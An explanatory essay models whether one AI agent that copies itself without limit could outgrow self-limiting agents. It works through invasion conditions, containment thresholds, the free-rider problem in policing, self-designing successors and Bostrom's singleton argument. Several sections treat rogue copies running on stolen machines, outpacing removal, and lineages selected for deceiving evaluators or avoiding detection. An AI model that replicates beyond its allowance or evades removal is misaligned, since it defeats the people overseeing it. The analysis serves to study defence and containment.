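# Whether One Unrestrained Replicator Can Outgrow a Population of Self-Limiting AI Agents

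## The question and what counts as being outgrown

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions of its own, such as running code, sending messages or renting machines. Because an agent is software, a second copy costs little more than the hardware to run it on, and an agent with access to its own files and to spare computers could in principle start that copy itself. If most agents limit how often they copy themselves and one does not, must that agent's descendants come to dominate, or can the others find and remove them in time? Biologists know this kind of problem from tumours and insect colonies, where some members of a group multiply freely and others hold back, and economists know a version of it from the theory of population and wages.

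Suppose a million agents keep their number steady by starting a replacement only when another agent shuts down. One agent stops following this limit, and the group made up of it and its descendants doubles every day. After ten days the group has 1,024 members, about a tenth of one percent of all agents. After seventeen days it has 131,072, still under an eighth of the total. It passes a million on the twentieth day and a billion on the thirtieth. A starting population of a million is large but plausible, given that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem, as *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) notes.

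The arithmetic is simple, but it holds only while every new copy finds a computer to run on, nobody shuts any of them down, and each one copies itself as freely as the first. Most of the disagreement is about those conditions.

### Replicators, self-limiting agents and defectors

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself whose traits resemble its own. Bacteria qualify, and so would an agent that installs itself on another machine. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) applies a stricter, Darwinian test, which also requires variation that offspring inherit and differences in how many offspring each variant leaves. An agent that copies its file of weights (the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how it behaves) makes an exact copy with little effort. In Hintze's account, such a line replicates but cannot evolve. This matters less at first for the million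 agents, because two variants already exist, one restrained and one not, and exact copying gives every descendant of the unrestrained one the same lack of restraint. Evolution becomes important later if the unrestrained line has to adapt to efforts to remove it.

A self-limiting agent could make more copies of itself than it does but holds back by design, by choice or because a rule binds it. An agent that has no means of copying itself does not count as self-limiting. The restrained majority consists of the self-limiting agents and the people and institutions on their side. Including them matters in practice because a cloud company can switch off machines that no agent controls.

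The unrestrained replicator, or defector, is an agent or lineage that turns all the resources it can get into more copies of itself. "Defector" comes from game theory, where it means a player who breaks a cooperative arrangement. It doesn't imply malice here, since a faulty restart routine could produce one. Biologists use "invasion" to mean the growth of a type that starts out rare in a population of another type. Invasion doesn't have to involve force, and a type can invade without taking over.

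Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems that can help add more agents to the population. A weight file sitting on a disk does not count, and a controller and its internal subagents count as one agent if they act as one system. A population can also grow without copying files, by recruiting agents that are already running. Because disk space is cheap, growth counted this way is limited by the hardware available to run agents.

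### Why an agent would hold back

The main reason for restraint is that populations tend to grow exponentially in a finite world, so each member's share must shrink. Hardin (1968) took this argument from Thomas Malthus in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. For agents, the finite resources are computing power and the energy to run it.

People have escaped this squeeze for about two centuries. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that they did so because many want fewer children than they could support and because humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child needs about 15 years to mature. Economies therefore outgrew populations, and average income rose. A copy of a mature digital mind is mature from the start, and Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of such a population at "days or less". Expansion into space would not help for long.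 Bostrom reckons that even if civilisation spread in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while unchecked copying would make the population grow exponentially.

In January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia processor usually used as the unit of comparison, and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If each copy needed its own H100, a line that doubled daily would need all of them by about the twenty-fourth day. In practice one chip can often serve many agents, but even a hundred agents per chip would delay that point by less than seven days.

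Supply grows much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. The capacity for running agents has grown faster, by a factor of 4.6 in a year compared with 2.6 for raw computing power, but it still doubles only every five and a half months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the record electrical power capacity at a single site at ten months.

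So copies would have to share the same earnings. Suppose the million agents each earn a dollar a day and need ten cents of it for hardware and power. If the population doubles daily and total earnings stay at a million dollars a day, each agent earns 50 cents a day after one doubling, 25 after two and 12.5 after three. A fourth doubling would leave each with 6.25 cents, which is too little, so the population stalls at ten million agents who earn just enough to keep running.

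Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, worked out how copying workers would drive down wages. He wrote about uploads, which are software models of particular human brains, but the reasoning depends only on a worker being copyable. An uploaded contract lawyer, for example, might agree to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. She would keep copying as long as wages stayed above that minimum, borrowing money if necessary. Even if most uploads refused to do the same, a few willing ones would be enough to push wages in the trade down to the lowest level that any of them would accept, and many of the other lawyers would lose their work. Hanson expected total wealth to rise throughout, while wages and wealth per copy fell. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that wages could end up near what a machine needs to subsist, which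 may be too little for a human being or for an older, less efficient digital mind.

Agents, or those who own them, might therefore agree to limit their numbers. Hanson thought some families of copies would centralise the decision about how many to make, to keep their price up. A government might impose limits instead. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that a universal basic income covering digital minds would need rules on reproduction almost immediately, and that one person, one vote cannot survive if anyone can mass-produce voters for a cause. By contrast, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, lists cheap duplication, a possible internal drive to replicate, and a lack of coordination to prevent it among the causes of rapid growth.

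Restraint benefits the group but not the individual member. Hardin's example was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from it and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals. Similarly, an agent that adds one copy of itself to a population of a million nearly doubles its income and cuts every other agent's income by about a millionth.

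Hardin also argued that appeals to conscience make matters worse over time, because people who heed them leave fewer descendants than people who do not. The physicist C. G. Darwin had already named these two types *Homo contracipiens* and *Homo progenitivus*, and suggested that the second would replace the first over perhaps hundreds of generations. The argument works only if parents pass their attitude on to their children, through genes or upbringing, and critics can fairly doubt how reliably that happens. Software can be copied exactly, which removes much of that doubt. Replacement could also happen much sooner, since twenty generations took only twenty days in the opening example.

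Hardin allowed an exception, though. If every family lived entirely on its own resources, parents who had too many children would lose those they could not feed, and nobody else would need to worry. The outcome for AI agents therefore depends a good deal on whether spare hardware is a commons or has owners who can guard it.

### Losing what one has and losing one's share

A group can be outcompeted in two ways. It can lose its resources until it dies out, which is how competition between organisms typically ends. It can also keep everything it has, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of total wealth shrinks towards zero. Secure ownership protects the majority only against the first. Bostrom drew this distinction when discussing competition between agents that keep up consciousness and enjoyment and agents that drop everything unproductive, but it applies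 just as well to self-limiting agents and defectors.

The following outcomes all begin with a majority that holds a million machines and a defector that holds one.

| Outcome | Majority's machines | Defector's machines | Majority's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The defector seizes existing machines | 1,000 | 999,001 | 0.1% |
| The defector builds new machines and takes none | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 0.1% |
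| The majority contains the defector in a ruinous fight | 100,000 | 100 | 99.9% |

The majority ends up with the same share after the seizure as after the building spree, but perfect enforcement of property rights would prevent only the seizure. Under a policy aimed only at the majority's share, the ruinous fight would count as a near-total success, even though the majority lost nine-tenths of its machines.

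Bostrom and Hanson disagree about how bad it is to lose only one's share. Bostrom calls it a disaster even if the original holdings stay safe, because the fast copiers use up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better purposes. The slower group might try to claim some of the new territory, but the more efficient copiers would tend to get there first. Hanson describes much the same outcome with far less alarm. He says those who do not want to copy themselves should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", and could grow steadily richer in absolute terms if they owned part of the firms that finance everyone else's copies. The two largely agree on the facts but differ on whether it counts as a loss when someone else takes resources that nobody yet owns.

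The comfortable version also might not last. Bostrom doubts that the slower group could keep its rivals from expropriating it in the long run. An owner of one machine in a thousand depends heavily on the goodwill of whoever controls the rest. Property rights also don't protect wages, so cheaper copies could ruin a self-limiting agent that owns nothing and lives on what its work earns, without anyone stealing from it. Hanson advised people in that position to acquire other assets beforehand.

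### Starting, passing and staying on top

The claim that one defector "wins" conflates three questions: whether it can start to grow, whether it can pass the majority, and whether it can stay ahead.

Whether a defector's line starts to grow depends on losses as much as on copying. Crawley and Tanaka write that a population grows only if additions outpace losses, and that agents are lost when their budgets run out, when they lose access to machines, or when someone detects them and shuts them down. A line that doubles each day and then loses 60% of its members shrinks by a fifth daily. In general, a defector can invade only if its growth rate (its copying rate minus its loss rate) exceeds the majority's when defectors are rare and almost all other agents are restrained.

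A line that has started may still never pass the majority. Suppose the defector can run only on machines with a particular security flaw, and there are 100,000 of them. It grows quickly for sixteen days, fills them all on the seventeenth, and stops at about 9% of the population. The copies could be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on what they do, but the majority still outnumbers them ten to one. In the opening example, nearly nine-tenths of the growth to a million happens in the last three days, so defenders who wait until the defector is a visible fraction of the population have very little time left to act.

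Whether an unrestrained replicator could stay dominant is harder to reason about. Hanson argues that uploads who "go wild" in copying would become more numerous in the short run but later lose out in both wealth and population, because lasting growth favours lineages that also invest in skills and copy only when it is profitable. He expects uploads that are too reluctant to copy to lose as well, so the argument offers little reassurance about self-limiting agents. The lineages he expects to win fall between these extremes. His argument also assumes that copies must earn or borrow the money for their hardware, a constraint that a lineage stealing its computing power would largely escape. Even a short period of dominance could be enough for a replicator to eliminate the self-limiting majority.

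Bostrom's best-known conclusion, also about the long run, is that only a singleton could keep such competition permanently in check. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

Mathematical models of invasion are most relevant to whether a defector can start spreading, while philosophical argument and models of expansion are more relevant to whether it can overtake the majority and stay ahead. Cancers, honeybee colonies, high-fertility human groups and laboratory populations provide cases in which restraint held or failed. For AI agents, the evidence comes from tests of what current systems can copy and from decades of defence against self-copying software.

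## The mathematics of invasion and containment

Whether a defector can start to spread depends on how fast it copies itself and how fast defenders work. Population biologists have long had formulas for the simple cases, and these hold for anything that copies itself, including software. The formulas show how fast defenders must work for a given copying speed, but the actual speeds have to be measured.

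### Constant growth rates

Let D be the number of defectors and R the number of restrained agents, growing at constant rates r_d and r_c (c for "cooperator", the opposite of a defector in game theory). If D₀ and R₀ are the starting numbers, then after time t there are D₀e^(r_d t) defectors and R₀e^(r_c t) restrained agents. Dividing one by the other gives

D/R = (D₀/R₀) × e^((r_d − r_c)t)

Only the difference between the two growth rates affects how the ratio of the two populations changes. Biologists call this difference the selection coefficient. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* used the same formula to predict the outcome of competition between cell lines from the growth rate of each.

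Suppose one defector starts among a million restrained agents, and the defectors double every week, more slowly than in the opening example. Their growth rate is ln 2, or 0.693 per week. The number of restrained agents stays constant, so r_c is zero. The defectors reach parity when 2^t equals a million, which takes just under 20 weeks. They make up 1% of all agents after 13 weeks and 99% after 27. If the restrained population instead doubled every five and a half months, which is Epoch AI's figure for the capacity to run agents, parity would come less than a week later.

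The same result in terms of shares is the replicator equation, the standard model of evolutionary game theory. Each type's share grows at a rate equal to its own growth rate minus the population's average. With two types, if x is the defectors' share, then

dx/dt = (r_d − r_c) × x × (1 − x)

This gives an S-shaped curve for the defectors' share of the population, which grows slowly while they are rare, fastest when they reach one half, and slowly again near the end. Their share can grow without any decline in the number of restrained agents, and all million of those are still running in week 27.

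Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, shows that a defector's advantage should be measured as the difference between its growth rate and the majority's, not their ratio. A defector growing at 0.11 per week among agents growing at 0.01 is eleven times as fast, while one growing at 0.70 among agents growing at 0.60 is only 17% faster. Both gain on the majority at the same speed because the difference is 0.10 per week in each case.

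Growth rates rarely stay constant once resources run short. Chevin considers two types with the same maximum population. The faster-growing type's advantage shrinks to zero as the environment fills up, and each type's share of the population stops changing. A defector with 9% of the agents when the last machine fills would stay at 9%. Selection can continue in a crowded population, though, if the faster-growing type can also sustain more copies on the same resources. A defector whose copies run on half the hardware, or accept half the pay, would keep gaining.

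A full population gives no protection against invasion if agents regularly shut down and their machines go to whichever agent claims them first. According to *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, a newcomer can invade a community at equilibrium if its intrinsic growth rate exceeds the residents' current growth rate, which is just enough to replace the members lost. Such residents are easy to outcompete for vacated machines.

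### The invasion condition

Now suppose that defenders find and shut down some of the copies. Let r be the defector's copying rate and m the removal rate, both per copy per week. The condition for invasion, that defectors outgrow the majority while they are rare, then becomes

r − m > r_c

Ecologists apply the same test to species, and *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* calls the left-hand side the "invasion growth rate" when the residents are at a steady state.

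Against a static majority, a defector that doubles weekly can invade unless the removal rate m exceeds 0.693 per week. Defenders therefore have to remove more than half of the existing copies every week, so that the average copy survives less than about ten days. If the defector doubles daily, the average copy must survive less than about 35 hours. Slower removal delays the defectors without stopping them. At a removal rate of 0.5 per week, they still grow at 0.193 per week, double about every three and a half weeks, and match the majority in number after about 72 weeks instead of 20.

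Crawley and Tanaka break the growth rate down further. In the version of their model for agents that work independently, each agent repeatedly tries to set up more agents. An attempt takes time τ and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of existing agents disappears during each attempt. The growth rate is then (κq − μ)/τ, which is positive only if q is greater than μ/κ. If a success adds two agents and a tenth of the population disappears during each attempt, a success rate above 5% is enough for growth. If defenders raise the losses to half, the agents need a success rate above 25%.

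Besides shutting copies down, defenders can make machines harder to break into (lowering q), limit how much computing power one stolen account can rent (lowering κ), or slow each attempt down (raising τ). Slowing attempts never turns growth into decline by itself, because τ only changes how fast the population grows or shrinks. The condition for growth doesn't depend on population size, so independent agents that can grow as a group of a thousand can also grow from one. That changes if copies help each other, because growth can then speed up as the population gets larger.

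### Extinction by chance

These growth rates are averages, and a lineage that starts with one agent may die out by chance. Suppose again that a defector copies itself at a rate of 0.693 per week and defenders remove it at a rate of 0.5. The lineage grows on average, but there is a fair chance that defenders catch the first agent before it copies itself.

To find the probability p that the whole lineage dies out, consider the first thing that happens to the founder. Defenders remove it with probability m/(r + m). Otherwise it makes a copy, and then two lineages have to die out independently, which has probability p². So

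p = m/(r + m) + p² × r/(r + m)

The solutions are p = 1 and p = m/r, and the smaller one is the probability that a single founder's lineage dies out. Here it is 0.5/0.693, or about 72%. Tavaré (2025), in *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics*, gives the general result that the probability of every founder's lineage dying out is m/r raised to the power of the number of founders. This is about 20% for five founders and about 4% for ten.

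Ten separate escapes over ten years are as likely to produce at least one established lineage as ten founders on one day, provided the rates stay the same and the attempts are independent. On average, the first success takes between three and four attempts. Defences too weak to contain an established lineage would still stop three single escapes in a row 38% of the time, so a record of three failed escapes is weak evidence that the defences are adequate.

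If the removal rate m exceeds the copying rate r, every lineage eventually dies out, but new ones may keep appearing. Tavaré also gives the average population in this case as θ/(m − r), where θ is the number of new founders arriving per week. With one new defector a week and a removal rate of 0.8, the average is about nine rogue copies. If removal slips to 0.70, still just above the copying rate, the average rises to almost 150. Defenders therefore want to keep removal well above copying, and a rising background count may show that this margin is shrinking.

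These calculations assume that each copy's fate is independent of the others'. That is doubtful for software, since a security patch could remove thousands of identical copies within hours, and thousands could get in through one newly found flaw. Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022), in *Quantifying invasibility*, show that when growth fluctuates, the average growth rate is a poor measure of the chance of invasion and can rise while that chance falls. Their formulas also use the variance of the growth rate, which nobody can estimate from a single escape.

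### Enforcement with a fixed capacity

A constant removal rate means that defenders catch twice as many copies when there are twice as many to catch. At some point they will run out of investigators, scanning capacity or cooperative cloud providers. Suppose they can remove at most C copies a week. A lineage of n copies adds rn copies a week, so it outgrows enforcement once n exceeds

C/r

The containment threshold is the number of copies above which the defector grows faster than defenders can remove it. If defenders can remove 10,000 copies a week and the defector doubles weekly, the threshold is about 14,400 copies. A lineage that starts from one copy reaches that size in just under 14 weeks, so defenders must be removing copies at full capacity by then to contain it.

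Containment can fail because defenders start one week too late. If they start in week 13, they face 8,192 copies and can clear them all in about nine days. If they start in week 14, they face 16,384, roughly 2,000 above the threshold, and that excess doubles every week. Nine weeks later, after 90,000 removals, more than a million copies remain. Without any enforcement, the defector would have reached a million only three weeks sooner.

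The threshold and the deadline depend on the defector's speed and the defenders' capacity as follows.

| Defector doubles every | Removals per week | Containment threshold | Time from one copy to threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Week | 10,000 | 14,400 | 13.8 weeks |
| Week | 20,000 | 28,900 | 14.8 weeks |
| Week | 100,000 | 144,000 | 17.1 weeks |
| Two weeks | 10,000 | 28,900 | 29.6 weeks |
| Day | 10,000 | 2,060 | 11 days |

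Doubling enforcement capacity gives defenders only one more doubling time to act, while halving the copying speed more than doubles the time available. If both take similar resources, defenders should focus on slowing copying and detecting it early, which helps much more than a large enforcement force that starts late.

If the removal rate is constant, the copying and removal rates determine whether the defector's lineage eventually dies out or takes over, apart from early luck. With a cap on removals, the same rates can lead to either outcome. Suppose defenders remove copies faster than they appear until removals reach the cap. The lineage then shrinks to nothing if it starts below a threshold size, at which new copies appear as fast as the cap allows defenders to remove them. If it starts above that size, it grows until it runs out of machines. Both outcomes are stable against small disturbances,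 and the lineage's size when enforcement begins determines which one occurs.

Reversing the bad outcome takes far more effort than preventing it. If the defector has access to a million machines and copying slows in proportion as they fill up, removing 10,000 copies a week would still leave it with about 985,000. To push it back down, defenders would have to remove copies faster than its maximum growth rate of about 173,000 a week, which occurs when half the machines are full. That is 17 times the capacity that would have been enough in week 13.

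Epidemiologists found the same pattern in models of COVID-19. In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) modelled a country the size of Germany where health workers could trace the contacts of a limited number of cases a day. They then added 4,000 undetected infections, most of them within a week, to represent returning holidaymakers. The outbreak stayed under control when tracing worked up to 718 observed cases a day, but not when the limit was 470. With the higher limit, the system could handle a single influx of 3,331 cases, but it became unstable after the second influx when they came every six weeks, and after the third when they came every three months.

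Contreras and colleagues also raised the number of people that each undetected case infects from 1.8 to 2, slightly above what tracing could contain. Cases rose slowly for about a hundred days, then steeply once they exceeded tracing capacity. In the model from *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, testing and tracing suppressed a disease with a basic reproduction number (new infections per case in a population without immunity) of 2.3. At 2.7, containment failed, and the share of people eventually infected jumped from near zero to about half. Defenders facing such a threshold may see little sign of trouble until shortly before they lose control.

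The analogy with AI agents is imperfect. Rogue copies may be harder to contain than an infection, because people recover without anyone's help, while a copy may run for as long as it has a machine. But enforcement could be easier to expand, since restrained agents could in principle copy themselves to do police work, while health authorities have to find and train contact tracers. If enforcement capacity grew as fast as the number of defectors, there would be no containment threshold, and the outcome would again depend on whether defectors copied themselves faster than they were removed. To expand enforcement this way, self-limiting agents would need permission to relax their limits in an emergency and a way to return to them afterwards.

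The restrained agents might not need to multiply to contain a defector. If each of a million agents removed one copy a week, the defector would outgrow their removals only above 1.44 million copies, which is more than the number of restrained agents. They could easily be strong enough to contain a defector they catch early, provided they are willing to remove its copies.

### Who pays for policing

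Suppose policing costs an agent five cents of each dollar it earns. An agent that restrains itself and polices keeps 95 cents. One that restrains itself but leaves policing to others keeps the full dollar and gets almost exactly the same protection, because one agent's contribution hardly changes the total amount of policing.

Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem and usually study it with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot and everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds. Players who contribute nothing do best, so contributions tend to fall. Punishing these players can prevent that, but *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that if punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff, cooperators who don't punish do better than those who do.

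Suppose the owners of restrained agents replace those that earn less with copies of those that earn more, and that this gives agents that skip policing a growth advantage of 0.05 per week. Under the formula for constant growth rates, if 99% of agents police at the start, only half still do after about 92 weeks. Enforcement capacity and the containment threshold also fall by about half, although every agent in the majority still limits its own copying. If no defector appears during that time, there may be no visible sign of the change.

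One remedy is to pay for enforcement in advance through a common fund, as societies do with police and courts. Game theorists call this pool punishment, as opposed to peer punishment, in which individuals punish on their own. A fund doesn't remove the temptation to let others pay. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that, for this reason, pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations in earlier models, even when players can opt out of the game. In the paper's own model, a matching fund that rewards cooperation can move a population from free riding to paying for punishment, especially if it also rewards those who contribute to the punishment fund. The rewards eventually disappear.

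Another remedy is to punish those who don't pay for punishment. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* tested this with human players. When players could choose between pool and peer punishment and non-payers also faced penalties, pool punishment prevailed over peer punishment and fewer players defected, but efficiency fell.

Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, studied a more centralised arrangement, in which followers choose whether to fund a leader who can punish any of them. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* reviews results including that cooperators can instead share the duty to punish at random, so that no one has to punish all the time. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists further conditions that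 help, including reputation, voluntary participation, competition between groups and interaction mainly with neighbours.

How much of this applies to AI agents is unclear. The models mostly assume that individuals drift towards the strategy with the highest payoff, and the experiments involve people playing for modest sums. Developers could make restraint and policing inseparable in an agent, and a cloud company could add the cost of enforcement to every customer's bill. Either would remove the choice that causes the problem. But an owner who can modify an agent has a reason to turn its policing off, just as a herdsman has a reason to add another animal, so someone would have to check that the policing stays on.

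Policing rogue software may also take few resources for what it achieves. Once one defender has learned to recognise a rogue copy, it can send the method to all the others with almost no effort. This would shrink the advantage of free riders without eliminating it, so free riding would take longer to erode enforcement.

### Agents that design their successors

So far we have assumed that every copy is as good at copying as its parent. But capable AI systems may also redesign themselves or write successors from scratch, and the successors may be better or worse at copying.

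Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s. Let fitness mean the number of copies that each agent leaves in the next generation. The change in the population's average of any trait is then the sum of two parts:

change in average trait = covariance of relative fitness with the trait + average change from parent to offspring

Relative fitness is an agent's fitness divided by the population average. The covariance between relative fitness and the trait is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The other part measures how much offspring differ from their parents in the trait, averaged over all offspring.

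If the trait is fitness itself and offspring are identical to their parents, only the covariance remains, and it equals the variance in fitness divided by the average. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930). A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. Suppose half the population are defectors with a fitness of 2 and half are restrained agents with a fitness of 1. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so average fitness rises by 0.17 in one generation. If every offspring were 10% less fit than its parent, the loss would exactly cancel this gain.

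Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI evolution as a branching tree of programs in which each program designs the next and no program ever recurs. Offspring can differ from their parents as much as one computer program differs from another, whereas biological mutations are mostly small and random. In the model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

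In this model, the long-run makeup of the population depends on the lineage exponent, the geometric mean of the factors by which a program's line of descendants multiplies each generation. A line that alternately quadruples and halves has an exponent of about 1.4, the square root of two. If one group of lineages has a higher exponent than all the rest, its share of the population tends to 100%. A program's own fitness can be a poor predictor of its exponent, because a mediocre program might design excellent successors.

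Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise. Harris's simplest counterexample is a single chain in which each program designs one successor and each successor is less fit than the last. Selection can't prevent this decline because there are no alternatives to select from.

Harris then adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only makes exact copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or approach. Locked copies preserve each improvement, so bad designs can no longer lower the whole population's fitness. If fitness has no upper limit, locking isn't enough to make unfit programs negligible.

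Consider a single defector that initially doubles but designs successors that are 10% less fit with each generation. Its line passes the invasion test at the start, multiplying by 2, then by 1.8, then by 1.62, and so on, but it peaks at 14 copies after seven generations and falls to about one after fourteen. A defector that copied itself exactly would have over 16,000 copies by then.

However, poor design protects the majority only if the defector can't also make exact copies of itself. If one in ten of its offspring is a locked copy, those copies double every generation and lag behind a pure copier's by only 3.3 generations. Copying a file exactly is much easier than designing a better agent, so a defector with access to its own files could probably meet the locking condition. A lineage that grows slowly at first but designs better successors could also overtake one that only copies fast,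 if chance doesn't wipe it out early on. Harris's equations track average numbers and omit this risk.

The model has larger gaps in its treatment of containment. Harris assumes that people control how much computing power each program gets, but a defector running on stolen machines would escape that control. The programs also don't communicate, form coalitions or adapt their designs to what others do. In a real attempt at containment, defenders would learn to recognise the defector's exact copies, and the fitness of those copies would fall. The defector would then have to change to survive, so its skill at designing successors would matter again.

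Defenders would also influence what kind of successors survive. Harris shows that if usefulness and the deception of human evaluators each add to a program's fitness and evolve independently, selection under locking maximises both. Similarly, if defenders remove only the copies they can recognise, the copies left to reproduce are the hardest to find, and the removal rate could fall even though the defenders work as hard as before.

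## The argument that only a common authority can stop the defector

The formulas for containment assume that defenders can act wherever the defector's copies run. But the computers are in many countries and belong to many firms, and some owners may refuse to help or be running the defector themselves. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could hold back the fastest copiers, but some steps in his argument are much stronger than others.

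### One agent in a hundred

The worry is that if 99 of 100 agents refrain from unlimited copying, the hundredth still decides whether it happens. Each agent can act alone, so the restraint of the others does not stop it.

Agents that are individually reliable can be unreliable as a group. If each of 100 agents has a 99% chance of refraining from defection, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is only about 37%. To keep the chance of any defection among a million independent agents to 1%, each would have to be 99.999999% likely to refrain. But copies of one model don't decide independently, so a million of them could be much safer than a million independent agents, or could produce thousands of defectors at once.

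The hundredth agent doesn't need to want descendants. Its owner might tell it to earn money and to start another copy with the same instructions whenever it has made twice its running costs. An agent with goals of its own has a good reason to hesitate before building a new and more capable system, which may not share those goals, but only a weak reason to hesitate before making an exact copy of itself.

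If nobody can undo an act, such as publishing the design of a weapon, one defector among a hundred agents is enough to decide the outcome. Unlimited copying is different, because the other 99 can still shut down the defector's copies while there are few of them. The short argument gives good reason to expect some agents to try it, but whether they succeed depends on who can remove the copies.

### Preventing defectors from arising

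Bostrom worried about agents that give up things like friendship, art and play to reproduce faster, but the reasoning applies to any trait that leaves an agent with fewer descendants, including restraint in copying. Bostrom thinks the only remedies are to stop the fast reproducers from arising or to change conditions so that they no longer reproduce faster.

Bostrom thinks prevention fails because some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could if uploading were possible. Even a perfect ban on new variants would not help, since these people would already be in the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. This premise is weaker for AI agents, because their developers choose the starting population's traits. But every developer, and everyone able to modify an agent later, would have to choose restraint.

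New variants could also appear later. Bostrom accepts that exact copying would rule out random errors, but agents also change by learning, gaining new abilities, picking up ideas from others and combining parts of different minds. Preventing every harmful result might require a society to forbid experiments and never reorganise, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

He mentions one partial safeguard, the safety pact. Before changing itself, an agent gives someone it trusts, perhaps an unmodified copy, the power to reverse the change if its values come out wrong. This could work well for agents that want to stay restrained, but it does not stop an owner who wants an unrestrained one.

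Probably nobody can prevent every defector, but preventing some still helps if enforcement works. Suppose one in 10,000 self-limiting agents turns into a defector each week. A population of a million would produce 100 defectors a week. At the copying and removal rates used earlier (0.693 and 0.8 per week), there would be about 930 rogue copies on average. Cutting new defectors to ten a week would reduce that to about 93.

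### Making restraint pay

The other remedy is to change which agents leave the most copies. Laws and institutions already influence this, and Bostrom proposes doing it deliberately. An authority could ban the most dangerous types of agent, restrict what they may own, tax them or subsidise their competitors. He prefers taxes to bans where the fast reproducers do useful work, because a tax keeps them in the jobs where they are worth most. He would leave many fast reproducers alone, since only those that reduce the total resources available to the others are a threat.

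Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent earns a dollar a day and spends ten cents on hardware and power. A tax of 90 cents a day on every copy above a quota would leave nothing to pay for more copies. A tax of 80 cents would cut the profit per copy from 90 cents to ten, so a lineage that financed its growth from profits would grow a ninth as fast. A lineage on stolen machines would pay no tax, so the authority would have to find and remove it. Because removal also changes which agents leave the most copies, policing by the restrained majority is a version of Bostrom's second remedy.

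Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect restrained agents without a common authority, even though people who value them could spend their own money to keep them going. His reasons also apply to copying limits. Powerful defectors might steal property or lobby for laws that favour them. Restrained agents might gradually lose their values, and the losses would add up unless as many agents changed in the other direction. And a million people might all want restrained agents to exist in the distant future while each leaves the others to pay for them.

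### Competition between powers

The next and most important premise is that a state could tax or ban fast copying at home, but states without such rules would outgrow it unless its rules also happened to maximise its output. Selection would then act on states as it had acted on agents. A state that expected to fall behind might even drop its limits before any rival overtook it.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the spread of farming to show how competition can lead to a result that nobody chose. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

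Modern history offers some evidence against this argument. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Constitutions and religions have also sustained disadvantageous practices for centuries. Assadi suspects that such practices may persist only while people live far enough above subsistence to tolerate some inefficiency and technology changes too quickly for any one set of institutions to displace the others.

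How long a restrained state could last depends on how much its limits slow its growth. If they lowered its annual growth rate by one percentage point, a rival that started at the same size would be ten times as large after about 230 years. If unlimited copying let the rival grow 5% a week faster, it would gain the same lead in 47 weeks. Chip supply currently grows far too slowly to allow that. Bostrom's warning that the "long run" could be quite short therefore depends on how fast anyone can build hardware.

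The premise also holds better for some limits than for others. Limiting the number of agents to keep their wages high lowers a state's output, but a rule against running copies on stolen machines probably makes the state richer, as rules against other kinds of theft do. Hanson, too, expected lineages that copy only when it is profitable to outlast those that copy wildly. A state that removed parasitic copies could well outgrow one that tolerated them, and it would not need a world authority to maintain this policy.

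### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, since it would have no outside competitors to punish it for inefficiency. His definition of a singleton is much broader than a world government. It includes a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight. It also includes a situation in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values.

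Even a moral code could be a singleton, if it were universal and self-enforcing. Bostrom imagines a code that requires its followers to favour one another. Under a similar code for copying, cloud companies and restrained agents might deal only with agents that respect the limits and shun those that don't. An agent cut off from most work and hardware would then gain by adopting the code. Bostrom says such a code could become universal if enough agents accepted it and monitoring was feasible.

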